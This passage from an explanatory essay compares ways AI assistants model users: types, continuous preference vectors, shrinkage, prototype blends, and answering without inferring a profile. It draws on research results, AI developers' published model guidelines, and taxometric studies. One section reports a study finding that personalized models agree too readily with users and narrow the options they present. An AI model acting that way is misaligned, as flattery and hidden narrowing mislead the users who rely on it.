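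The personas mostly agreed with one another and were less diverse than the weighted users. A single response won a majority of the personas' votes on about 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the weighted users. At least five of the eight responses received votes on about 30% of prompts with the personas and 60% with the weighted users.

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble real people, and a setting in their method controls how much those users disagree, so their result can't be used to estimate how much real preferences vary. It is still a reason to distrust tests that rely on personas, because one reward model scored the responses for all 1,000 personas and may have given them nearly the same preferences.

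### How many questions it takes

A continuous model is of little use to a new user if it needs hundreds of answers first. Recent methods need far fewer, partly because they select which questions to ask. PReF tracks which user vectors remain plausible and asks the user to compare two responses for which those vectors' predictions differ widely. If earlier answers already show that the user likes technical language, it might offer two equally technical responses, only one of which is reassuring. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

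Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons so the system could learn their preferences, then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalized one. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is one of the few tests in which real people judged answers written for them. But some of the gain may come from changes that nearly all the volunteers would have liked. A comparison with answers personalized for somebody else would have shown how much came from tailoring answers to the individual.

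Other researchers report similar or smaller numbers:

- Poddar and colleagues suggest that a new user could answer between two and eight survey questions. In their simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions carefully halved the number needed.
- In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy on Chatbot Arena data rose from 60% with one comparison per user to 65% with two and 73% with three. A fourth brought no improvement.
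- Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used correlations between preferences to predict answers to questions that the system had not asked. Their method matched 81% of users' preferences, compared with 69% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions.

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of questions they ask users by treating every answer as certain. Each comparison rules out all the user vectors that disagree with it, so a careless click can rule out the right one.

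Fifteen choices between two options cannot describe a user precisely, because they have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond about six dimensions, and spreading those outcomes evenly over six scales allows only five or six levels on each. After 15 questions, a user vector is therefore hardly finer than a set of coarse labels. Its advantage is that the system can combine the six scales freely, without learning about thousands of types separately.

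### Data, opacity and changing preferences

Critics can reply that these methods still need a lot of data, even if it comes from other people. PReF learns its features best when several users judge the same pair of responses, but few public datasets contain such overlaps, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied heavily on language models to simulate users. A few questions per user are also not enough in every setting. In PREC's robotics tests, two methods that learn a user vector did worse than clusters even with 100 ratings per user.

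Real users may supply less than that. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries, users had fewer than six conversations on average. LoRe predicted 71% of choices in its developers' tests on PRISM. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest with a smaller language model, in which LoRe predicted 60%, no better than a single shared model.

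Lee and colleagues blame methods that treat a vector estimated from a few answers as exact. Their method represents each user as a distribution, as variational preference learning does, and compares that distribution with patterns shared across the population. It was the most accurate method they tested on PRISM with one to nine comparisons per new user, and its lead over the next best method was largest with only one. This supports the view that continuous models can work with scarce data if they also use data from other users, as shrinkage does.

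A system can also estimate a user's trade-offs before the user has answered any questions. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model's estimates of this kind were about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed users. Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task, not of the individual, so the estimates are closer to an improved model of the typical user than to a personal model.

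A more serious problem is that users can't dispute a value of −0.7 on the fourth dimension, as they could the label "layperson", if they don't know what the dimension measures. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name their dimensions by showing GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. GPT-4 produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits the researchers had built into their simulated users. Users could adjust a scale with a name like that themselves.

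Real preferences may not produce dimensions that are so easy to name. Different sets of dimensions can also give the same predictions, because rotating the features and the user vectors together leaves every score unchanged. A named scale is therefore one convenient description of the user among several. Storing the reasons for each guess, as Rich proposed, would help, since a user can dispute the evidence ("I bought that for my brother") without understanding the vector.

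Preferences also change. A patient newly diagnosed with kidney disease may want plain explanations in January and technical ones by June. A continuous model can follow this change gradually, whereas a model based on types has to switch the patient from one type to another. To keep up, though, the system has to give old answers less weight, which leaves it with less data. If it relies on only the last 15 answers, its estimate will always be as rough as it was after the first 15.

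Other needs last only minutes. Rich suggested keeping long-term facts about a user separate from short-term ones, and putting effort into each in proportion to how long it will stay useful. A request for flights to New York shows where someone wants to go today, but tomorrow the same person may ask about meeting a passenger arriving from there. The factorized models described here mostly keep one vector per user for all occasions. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt to the particular request and to follow changes over time.

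## The case for combining types with individual adjustment

Types need little data, but user vectors work better when there is plenty, so many researchers see no reason to choose between them. An assistant can treat a new user as typical of some group, then correct that guess as it learns about the person. Grundy did a rough version of this in 1979. The main question is how quickly the assistant should abandon its first guess, and there is a standard statistical method for deciding that.

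### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means pulling an estimate about one person towards a group average, and pulling less as data on that person accumulate:

estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (type average)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of observations of the user. The noise in a single observation is σ², which is large if the same person wants a detailed answer one day and a short one the next. The spread of people within the type is τ², which is small if its members want similar things.

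Suppose that σ²/τ² is 10, that laypeople on average want a technical level of 3 out of 10, and that one layperson's choices average 9. After two observations, w is 17%, so the assistant aims for 4. After ten, w is 50% and it aims for 6, and after ninety, w is 90% and it aims for 8.4. The type average counts as much as ten observations of the user. Insurers have used the same formula since the 1960s to set premiums for customers with few past claims.

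If the assistant used only the type average, its expected squared error would be τ², however long it had known the user. If it used only the user's own average, the error would be σ²/n. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, the errors are:

| Observations | Type average alone | Own average alone | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The type average beats the individual average until the tenth observation, and shrinkage beats both throughout.

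Good types help a great deal when a system has few observations of a user, but hardly at all once it has many. The same arithmetic can be used to compare shrinking towards the type average with shrinking towards the average of the whole population. Suppose the types account for half of the variance between people, so that the variance is 2 across the population and 1 within each type. After two observations, the error is 1.43 with the population average and 0.83 with the type average. After ninety, the errors are 0.105 and 0.100.

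*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes hierarchical Bayes, a form of shrinkage, as the dominant way to estimate individual tastes in marketing, where researchers often have only ten to twenty answers per person. The paper also warns that the method can distort estimates for atypical consumers.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested shrinkage on 1,394 people in PRISM who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. A shared reward model predicted the scores, and Raj adjusted its predictions with two numbers, one for how generous a rater was and one for how strongly their scores followed the model's. The typical error was 25.5 points when everyone had the same two numbers, 23.7 when each person had their own, and 23.3 when Raj shrank the personal numbers towards the population average. Shrinkage was more accurate than the shared adjustment once each person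 had given five ratings, while the purely individual adjustment needed 20 to match the shared one.

With about three ratings per person, though, shrinkage did worse than the shared adjustment. Poor estimates of σ² and τ² are a likely cause, because shrinkage cannot do worse on average when both are known exactly. For generosity, σ²/τ² is about 4.8 in Raj's figures, so a person's own ratings should get half the weight once there are roughly five of them.

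These results support the formula but show little about raters' tastes. Most of the improvement came from correcting for generous and harsh raters, but adding ten points to all of a rater's scores does not change which response they prefer. The adjusted model picked the preferred response 68% of the time, the same as the unadjusted model.

Raj also checked whether demographic groups could replace the personal numbers. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to either number, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in generosity. Prototypes like those in *P-GenRM*, which group people by their inferred preferences, did much better. In a stricter test on conversations not used for fitting, they reduced the error by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for shrinkage towards the population average. The combined view recommends shrinking each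 person's estimates towards a prototype, but none of the methods compared did this.

### Membership weights

The formula above assumes that each user has one type. Membership weights drop that assumption. They are numbers that say how far a user belongs to each type, and they cannot be negative and must add up to one. If a member of type k would choose the technical answer with probability λₖ, a user with weights g₁ to g_K would choose it with probability

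P = g₁λ₁ + g₂λ₂ + … + g_Kλ_K

Pure types are the special case in which one weight equals 1 and the others equal 0.

In the blood test example, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople 20%. A veterinary nurse who is 75% expert and 25% layperson would choose it 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time.

Being 75% sure that the nurse is an expert also gives 65% for the first choice, but the later predictions differ. If the nurse picks the technical answer, a system that treats the nurse as one type or the other raises its probability for "expert", and its next prediction rises to 75%. With enough choices, its prediction will settle on 80% or 20%. If the nurse is a blend and the system has the right weights, the prediction stays at 65%. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007)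 compares partial membership to mixed ancestry. A person with ancestors from two populations has genes from both, rather than belonging to one of them with some uncertainty.

Erosheva and colleagues used such weights to describe disability among older Americans, based on whether they could manage 16 everyday activities such as dressing and cooking. They also proved that a types model with Kᴶ types can exactly reproduce a blend of K profiles, where J is the number of questions. For two profiles and 16 activities, that is 65,536 types, so the blend is a far more compact way to express the same thing.

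Blends and continuous models also differ little, because LoRe puts the same restriction on its user weights, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) points out.

### Prototypes and ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses membership weights to build a reward model. In one version, a neural network places responses in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each user has an ideal point in that space, and responses closer to it score higher. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, which the system learns from all users' comparisons of responses. For example, if two prototypes have technical levels of 2 and 8, a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal level of 6.5.

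A new user starts at the average of all earlier users. The system then keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and fits only that person's weights. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes and not with the number of dimensions in the space, which may be in the hundreds.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 92% of new users' choices when given ten comparisons from each user, while earlier methods that treated all new users alike predicted about 55%. But the data made this easy, because most of the simulated users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one, so two prototypes described everyone perfectly.

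PAL did badly on real users in a test that *P-GenRM* reports. The test used PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) that selects people from Chatbot Arena and PRISM whose preferences seem to leave room for personalization. With the smaller of two language models, PAL predicted 57% of choices on each dataset, while a single model shared by all users predicted 67% on Chatbot Arena and 63% on PRISM. The developers of a rival system ran the test and may have tuned PAL less carefully than their own system. But variational preference learning, which has no prototypes, also did worse than the shared model, so the problem is probably not specific to blending prototypes.

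### Weights that change with the request

The same person may want rigour in a medical answer and humour in a birthday message. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several small reward models using a router, a network that sets the weight of each model according to the request.

Shen and colleagues offer a proof to justify using several models. They assume that the population consists of groups with different preferences, that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry rule, and that every group makes up at least some minimum share of the people behind each request. Under these assumptions, more data or computing power cannot reduce the prediction error of any single Bradley–Terry model below a certain level. That level rises as the groups' preferences move apart and as the smallest group grows.

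In the blood test example, if half of users are experts and half are laypeople, the best single model gives everyone a 50% chance of choosing the technical answer. Its average log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is 0.69. A model given each user's type would predict 80% for experts and 20% for laypeople, and its loss would be 0.50. The difference of 0.19 comes entirely from using one model for two groups. The remaining 0.50 is due to people's own inconsistency.

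The proof is an argument against the single shared model, not for types in particular, since user vectors could close the same gap. Two reward models are also not enough on their own. A mixture that weights them equally for every user still predicts 50%, so the benefit depends on finding the right weights.

MiCRo works in two stages. It first trains the reward models and the router together on ordinary comparisons, without labels for what each person cared about. It then adjusts the router using a few comparisons that come with a stated context, such as a wish for scientific rigour. This adjustment gives more weight to reward models that assigned a high probability to the preferred response and less to those that assigned a low one.

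With 50 such examples for each criterion, MiCRo predicted 82% of choices on a dataset called RPR, compared with 66% for a single reward model. On another, HelpSteer2, the figures were 78% and 76%. The comparison was uneven because MiCRo had information about context that the single model lacked. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on a much larger general dataset, MiCRo's advantage on RPR shrank to 81% against 80%. The contexts were also explicit and partly synthetic, whereas assistants often have to infer what real users want.

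### Scores from similar users

*P-GenRM* combines the two kinds of information more directly. Its reward model reads a few of a user's past choices, writes a description of what that person probably wants in the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores the response against them. Because each attempt involves guesswork, the system can repeat this several times and average the scores. It also assigns the user to one of 50 prototypes, finds the most similar users within that prototype and scores the response as if each of them had made the request.

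The benchmark results show how much each part contributes:

| Scores used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 individual | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 individual | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 individual | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 individual, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 individual, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Similar users were a poor substitute for the person's own data, but adding eight of them to 16 individual scores raised accuracy by two points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. This was slightly more accurate than doubling the individual scores to 32, and it took less computation. The difference in accuracy between these two methods could be chance, because the standard errors are as large as 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.9 on PRISM. Adding 16 similar users made the predictions worse than adding none, perhaps because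 the extra users were less similar.

P-GenRM adds the average individual score to the average score from similar users instead of using the shrinkage formula, so the two scores always count equally. Equal weighting may be reasonable for someone with three past choices, but the score for a user with 300 should depend much less on other people.

### Choosing the prototypes

Combining the two approaches still requires deciding what the types are. Shen and colleagues set the number of reward models by hand, though performance stayed fairly stable once there were enough. P-GenRM was also not very sensitive to the number of prototypes. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 73.2% with 25 prototypes, 74.3% with 50 and 73.5% with 125, and these differences are within the margin of error.

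The content of the prototypes matters more, because a blend can't go beyond the range they cover. If the most technical prototype is at level 8, no set of weights will produce a 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future systems keep learning new prototypes. They also point out that many preference datasets come from annotators who followed strict rules about what counts as a good response. Prototypes learned from such data will miss tastes that the rules excluded.

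Developers can instead choose which qualities to combine. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts with several versions of a language model, each trained on a different reward function. It uses a person's comparisons to estimate how much they care about each reward, then merges the versions in those proportions. Each reward has a clear meaning, but the person can only get a mixture of qualities that the developers thought to include.

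### Short conversations

When σ²/τ² is 10, the type average still has 83% of the weight after two observations. Many conversations provide no more than two, so a combined system will often behave almost like a types model.

This is harmless if the type is right. But suppose the system mistakes an expert for a layperson, and the averages of the two types are three units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation within a type. With the variances used earlier, the expected squared error after two observed choices is 7.1, compared with 0.83 for a correctly classified user. Ignoring the type and using only the expert's two choices would give an error of 5. After ten choices the error is still 2.75 instead of 0.5, and the mistake stops mattering much only after about ninety.

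A better system would revise the type as well as the estimate. In the blood test example, three technical choices made "expert" 64 times as likely as "layperson". But revising the type works only if the user makes informative choices. Someone who asks one question and leaves gets an answer based on the first guess.

### Interpreting a blend

If nobody knows what the prototypes represent, a description of a user as 30% one prototype and 70% another is about as hard to dispute as a user vector.

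Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined this problem in MiCRo and similar reward models. They trained the models on Reddit questions from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and checked whether the components specialized. MiCRo gave its five components almost equal weight on every question. On average, only half of the 50 questions on which a component had the most weight came from the area the researchers had assigned to it. The weights therefore revealed very little about what the model was doing.

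The researchers then changed the training to favour weights concentrated on a few components and penalize components that behaved alike. The share of matching questions rose to 85%. For a question about crushing garlic ten minutes before cooking, the model now gave 88% of the weight to the cooking component. Overall accuracy fell from about 73% to 70%, but the new model adapted better to individual preferences. With 50 examples, its accuracy on RPR rose by 26 points, compared with 10 for a conventional mixture.

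Wang and colleagues had to move the blend most of the way back towards pure types to make it readable. The resulting components also describe subjects, such as cooking, rather than kinds of people. A user could learn which component handled a question, but not how the system modelled the person asking it.

P-GenRM's written criteria are easier to read. For one user who wanted music recommendations, the system gave helpfulness 30 points out of 100, factual accuracy 20 and clear writing 15. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it added 15 points for philosophical openness. A user could check and correct a list like that. But the scores borrowed from similar users depend on those users' past choices, which an assistant could not show without revealing something about them.

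## The case for not inferring who the user is

Types, user vectors and blends all require the system to infer something the user has not said. An assistant could instead respond to the request, and to whatever users choose to say about themselves, without inferring a profile. If someone pasted in blood test results without comment, the assistant would write a response that suits the range of people who might send such a message, ask a question if the answer matters, or check a setting that the user can read and change. It would not use the person's past chats or income to guess whether they were a doctor.

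### Answering, asking and settings

Suppose that 30% of the people who send uncommented blood test results are experts and 70% are laypeople. The assistant can write a technical answer, a plain one, or a layered one that opens with a plain summary and puts the technical detail below it. The values in this table, out of 10, are invented:

| Answer | Value to experts | Value to laypeople | Average |
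|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Plain | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Layered | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The layered answer has the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. A single shared model could easily miss it. If people always choose the answer they value more, 70% of comparisons between the plain and layered answers favour the plain one, and those comparisons don't record how much the experts lose by getting the plain answer.

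Perfect knowledge of each user would raise the average to 8.3, since experts would get the technical answer and laypeople the plain one. But a system that guesses the user's type and is right 70% of the time averages only 6.6, which is worse than giving everyone the layered answer. It has to be right about 77% of the time to break even. Inference therefore has to beat a well-designed general answer, which is harder than beating a badly designed one. The example doesn't show that inference is always a mistake, since a system could also send the layered answer whenever it was unsure.

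Asking the user also brings the average to 8.3, minus the points lost to the interruption. In this example, asking is worthwhile if the interruption loses less than 1.3 points. Asking isn't worthwhile when the possible answers barely differ.

Answering for a range of people can also mean protecting a minority of them. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should reply that some people believe in it and some don't, and mention the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. OpenAI marked a flat "no" as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. Most adults who ask will find the recommended reply evasive, but it does them very little harm.

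Settings such as ChatGPT's style controls let an assistant adapt to someone without guessing. A nurse could also write once that they want technical explanations. Memories are a harder case. A user may be able to read and edit a note about their fear of failure, but the system still inferred it. A strict version of this view would allow only notes that the user wrote or approved.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

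Both companies restrict inference, but neither forbids it. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, and suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic applies this mainly to dangerous requests. Claude should refuse some of them even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. It should help with others, where the possible harm is small, even if most senders mean badly.

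The constitution also tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are explicit or implicit signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. OpenAI's age prediction, by contrast, relies on indirect signals.

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. A new section covers memories, past conversations and other context, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German-language report, describes its rules:

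- The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience.
- It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded itself.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed.
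- Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.
- If users ask how it used context, it should answer fully and correctly. They should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

The section also covers what the model reveals to other people. For example, if a user once mentioned being pregnant, an email the model drafts to their colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy.

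Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes close to the case against user models. According to the passage, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The model may suggest that a user will regret an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

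These rules describe what the companies want, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow them.

### Where the products pull the other way

The same documents also encourage models to learn about users. The new section explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need this understanding to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Few people will write down all their preferences, so an assistant has to learn some of them in other ways.

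Memory features increase the pressure to infer who the user is. OpenAI has a rule against treating one request as a lasting preference, but it designed ChatGPT's memory to find lasting preferences in many requests.

Openness can also conflict with tact. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI wants the model to work information about the user into an answer silently or naturally where possible. That avoids clumsy openings such as "As a kidney patient, you…", but a user who doesn't notice the personalization is unlikely to ask about it. Jarin and colleagues' tests showed that Claude's memory is easier to check, but it also records things users never asked it to store.

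### How people rate personalized answers

If inferred profiles made answers much better, users might reasonably accept these drawbacks. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested whether they do, using 550 real conversations between 50 people and a chatbot. Most earlier tests used invented users, with language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues paid three people to judge each of three steps: extracting facts about a user from conversations, choosing which facts are relevant to a new request, and using those facts in an answer.

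For the first step, a language model listed attributes such as "user is a Java developer", and the raters made 5,949 judgments about whether the conversations supported them. They found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Across both kinds of data, they flagged 1,225 attributes as uncertain or wrong. In 54% of these cases the model had overgeneralized, for instance by inferring from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In 16% it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as when it attributed five years of marketing experience to someone who had asked for a fictional cover letter.

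For the second step, the raters made 11,919 judgments about whether an attribute should affect the answer to a particular request. Each rater marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, whereas five language models marked 40 to 60%. One small model marked being "a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The models' judgments agreed with one another more than the raters' did, so comparing several models would not have exposed the problem. The true share of relevant attributes in everyday use is probably below 20%, because the researchers had already removed pairings of users and requests that seemed to offer little to personalize.

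In the third step, five models wrote answers using only attributes that most raters had considered relevant. The raters then compared each personalized answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalized answer. In 54.6% of 1,101 judgments, they rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, while the averages from language models acting as judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The raters slightly preferred the personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but personalization made the answers of two open-weight models worse.

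These results show that developers who rely on language models as judges will overestimate the benefits of personalization. They don't show that personalization was useless, because the 54.6% includes ties and an average of 3.18 is a small improvement. Several of the model judges gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned the user's attributes, such as those beginning "Given your interest in machine learning", while the raters had little preference either way. Models that mentioned attributes more often when writing also tended to rate such answers higher when judging, although that comparison covers only five models.

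Zhang and colleagues fixed much of what went wrong in the first two steps. When a small classifier checked 250 attributes and sent the unsupported ones back for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Training a model on the raters' judgments raised the share of its chosen attributes that were relevant from 27% to 61%. But better extraction and selection would not have changed the result of the third step, because the models there already had attributes that people had chosen. Reward models trained to predict the ratings in that step did no better than the best language models, with a correlation of about 0.3.

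The study may underestimate what personalization can do, for two reasons. First, the raters were judging on behalf of strangers, and they agreed with each other only modestly. Second, the users had never made the requests themselves. The researchers had taken them from a general collection of prompts and paired them with the users. Someone with kidney disease who asks about their own creatinine has much more to gain from a memory than someone whose profile is paired with a random question about music theory. In Shenfeld and colleagues' trial of PReF, volunteers judged answers written for them and usually preferred the personalized ones. But they had deliberately shown the system their preferences first, which is closer to asking users what they want than to inferring it from old conversations.

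### Narrower and more agreeable answers

Personalization can also make answers worse in ways that users may not notice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models for three problems: bringing up personal information unnecessarily, narrowing the range of views or options to fit the user's known preferences, and agreeing too readily with the user's opinions. When the models received user profiles and retrieved memories, their performance fell by an average of 46% on the first problem, 42% on the second and 62% on the third.

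The exact figures may be unreliable, because the framework generates its test data automatically, and Zhang and colleagues found that synthetic data can misrepresent real users. The direction is still plausible, because a model without information about a user's opinion can't adjust its answer to match and has to answer the question on its merits. Users also have trouble detecting narrowing, because they never see the options that the assistant left out.

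This problem affects accurate user models as well as inaccurate ones. A user may want answers that match their politics, and a system that correctly infers this will score well on preference comparisons while giving them a poorer picture of the subject. Better estimates of the user, whether from types or vectors, would not help. The assistant would have to leave the information out or use it only for some purposes, such as choosing an answer's length but not its conclusions.

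### The default user

An assistant that doesn't infer who the user is still makes assumptions about them. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to assume that users generally have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that the models would not ask trivial questions. Such a person might speak fluent English, have no chronic illness and know little medicine. Users who don't resemble that person have to explain their circumstances to get equally good answers. Critics can therefore argue that refusing to infer is not neutral, because the assistant then treats everyone like the people the developers had in mind.

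The layered answer has the same weakness. Its average of 7.0 depends on the assumption that 30% of senders are experts. If 90% were, the technical answer would be best, with an average of 8.3. Answering for everyone who might be asking requires someone to choose one set of membership weights for the whole population.

Defenders can accept all this and reply that a shared default is easier to notice and correct than a private guess. Because everyone gets the same default, outsiders can test it and complain about it. Someone who finds an explanation too simple can ask for a technical one, and under OpenAI's rules that instruction outranks anything the model has inferred. But if the system had simplified the answer because the user mentioned a low income, they might never learn that a better version existed.

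Relying on users to say what they need works less well for people who don't know what to ask for. A patient with kidney disease may not realize that it changes the meaning of a flagged test result, and so may not mention it. An answer that suits most people could then frighten them. But it may be best for the assistant to ask about existing conditions, since a wrong guess about kidney disease could be more dangerous than no guess.

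Correcting the default is also a burden, and it falls on the same people each time. An editable setting reduces this to a single correction if the user finds the setting and the assistant follows it. For someone who never opens the settings, an inferred profile may be the only way to get a better answer.

A complete ban on inference would be unworkable. An assistant that replies in Portuguese to a message in Portuguese has inferred something about its user, as has an assistant that uses technical terms because the user did. A more practical rule would let the assistant use a message's wording to answer that message, but not to guess the sender's age, income or politics, or store those guesses.

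## Do people and their preferences fall into distinct types?

An algorithm told to sort users into five clusters will do so whether or not the users form natural groups. To find out whether real types exist, researchers need a test that can also show there are none. Psychologists have developed such tests for personality and mental disorders, and most of the results support continuous differences. Preferences for AI responses are harder to test, partly because ordinary preference comparisons often contain too little information.

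### How to test for a category

Psychologists call a category with a real underlying boundary a taxon. Biological sex is a plausible example, but "tall people" is not, because height is continuous and someone has to choose the cutoff. Taxometric analysis tests for the patterns that a real boundary would produce in the relationships between several measurements. The psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed it, at first to test Meehl's idea that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a taxon.

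One taxometric procedure would work like this for medical knowledge. Researchers give everyone three tests, sort people by their score on the first, and divide them into slices. Within each slice they calculate the covariance of the other two tests, which measures how far high scores on one go with high scores on the other. Suppose that experts and laypeople are real categories, and that the test scores are unrelated within each category. If a share p of the people in a slice are experts, and experts score D points higher on both tests, the covariance is

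p(1 − p)D²

With D = 10, the covariance is 9 in a slice where 10% of people are experts and 25 in a slice where half are. It therefore peaks where the two groups are evenly mixed. If medical knowledge is continuous, the covariance stays roughly level from slice to slice.

Real curves are bumpy, and for decades researchers judged them by eye. Since 2007 they have had a numerical alternative, the comparison curve fit index:

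1. Draw the curve for the real data.
2. Simulate data that match the real sample but have a continuous structure, and more data that match it but contain two categories.
3. Draw the curves for both kinds of simulated data, and measure how far the real curve lies from each.
4. Divide the distance from the continuous curve by the sum of the two distances.

If the real curve is 0.02 from the continuous curve and 0.06 from the categorical one, the index is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum, values above 0.55 favour a category, and values in between are ambiguous. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reports that in simulations where the right answer was known, averaging the index over several procedures gave that answer 99.4% of the time.

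The test checks for one boundary at a time, between a category and everyone else, so someone who believes in five types would have to test for each of them.

### Mostly continuous differences

Haslam and colleagues combined 317 findings from 183 articles that had used the index. Of these, 75.7% favoured a continuum, 16.7% favoured a category and 7.6% were ambiguous. The overall index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

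When the findings were sorted into 17 domains, none clearly favoured categories. Normal personality, anxiety disorders and mood disorders were consistently continuous. So was a mixed domain that included interest in science, religious fundamentalism and a sense of vocation. These traits are closer to what might be useful for an assistant to know about a user.

Older studies favoured categories much more often. Among findings made without the index, 57.8% did so. The change is clearest for schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia. There, 29 of 33 findings made without the index supported a category, compared with only one of the 11 made with it.

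Results from the newer method were no more categorical in larger samples, or in clinical samples, where mental disorders are much more common. For mental disorders, the average index was 0.40 in clinical samples and 0.41 in community samples. This is some evidence against the concern that the method misses rare types because samples include too few people who belong to them. A sample of 600, for example, contains about six people from a type that makes up 1% of the population.

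Haslam and colleagues found six psychological candidates for real categories: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Their criteria were lenient, requiring only that a different research group had replicated the categorical result at least once and that most findings agreed with it. Five of the six had been replicated only once, and for pedophilia the categorical findings outnumbered the others by just four to three.

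### Categories created by recruitment

The case for autism being a distinct category now looks weaker. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies, mostly of autism, ADHD and language disorders. All five that tested whether ADHD as a whole is a category favoured a continuum, as did both studies of language impairment. The four that tested autism as a whole concluded that it is a category, but they had all to some degree combined people recruited in different ways, for example by adding clinic patients to volunteers from the general population. This can leave out many of the people in between.

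Toffalini and colleagues simulated the problem by generating a single continuous trait, giving a diagnosis to the top 1% of people, and combining 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who had the diagnosis. The data contained no real category, yet the index had a median of 0.88 over 1,000 runs and never fell below 0.80. A standard clustering method also selected two groups over one.

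Developers who collect preference comparisons could make the same mistake. If they recruit 500 doctors and 500 people with no medical background, they will probably find two clusters of medical knowledge. Recruiting nurses, carers and people with long illnesses as well might have filled the gap between the clusters.

Merging samples does not always have such a large effect. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable link between merging samples and the index value in their larger collection of studies. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated people from a single population, the median index was 0.47, which counts as ambiguous even though the trait was continuous by design. An ambiguous result is therefore only weak evidence that a category might exist.

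### The dispute over four personality types

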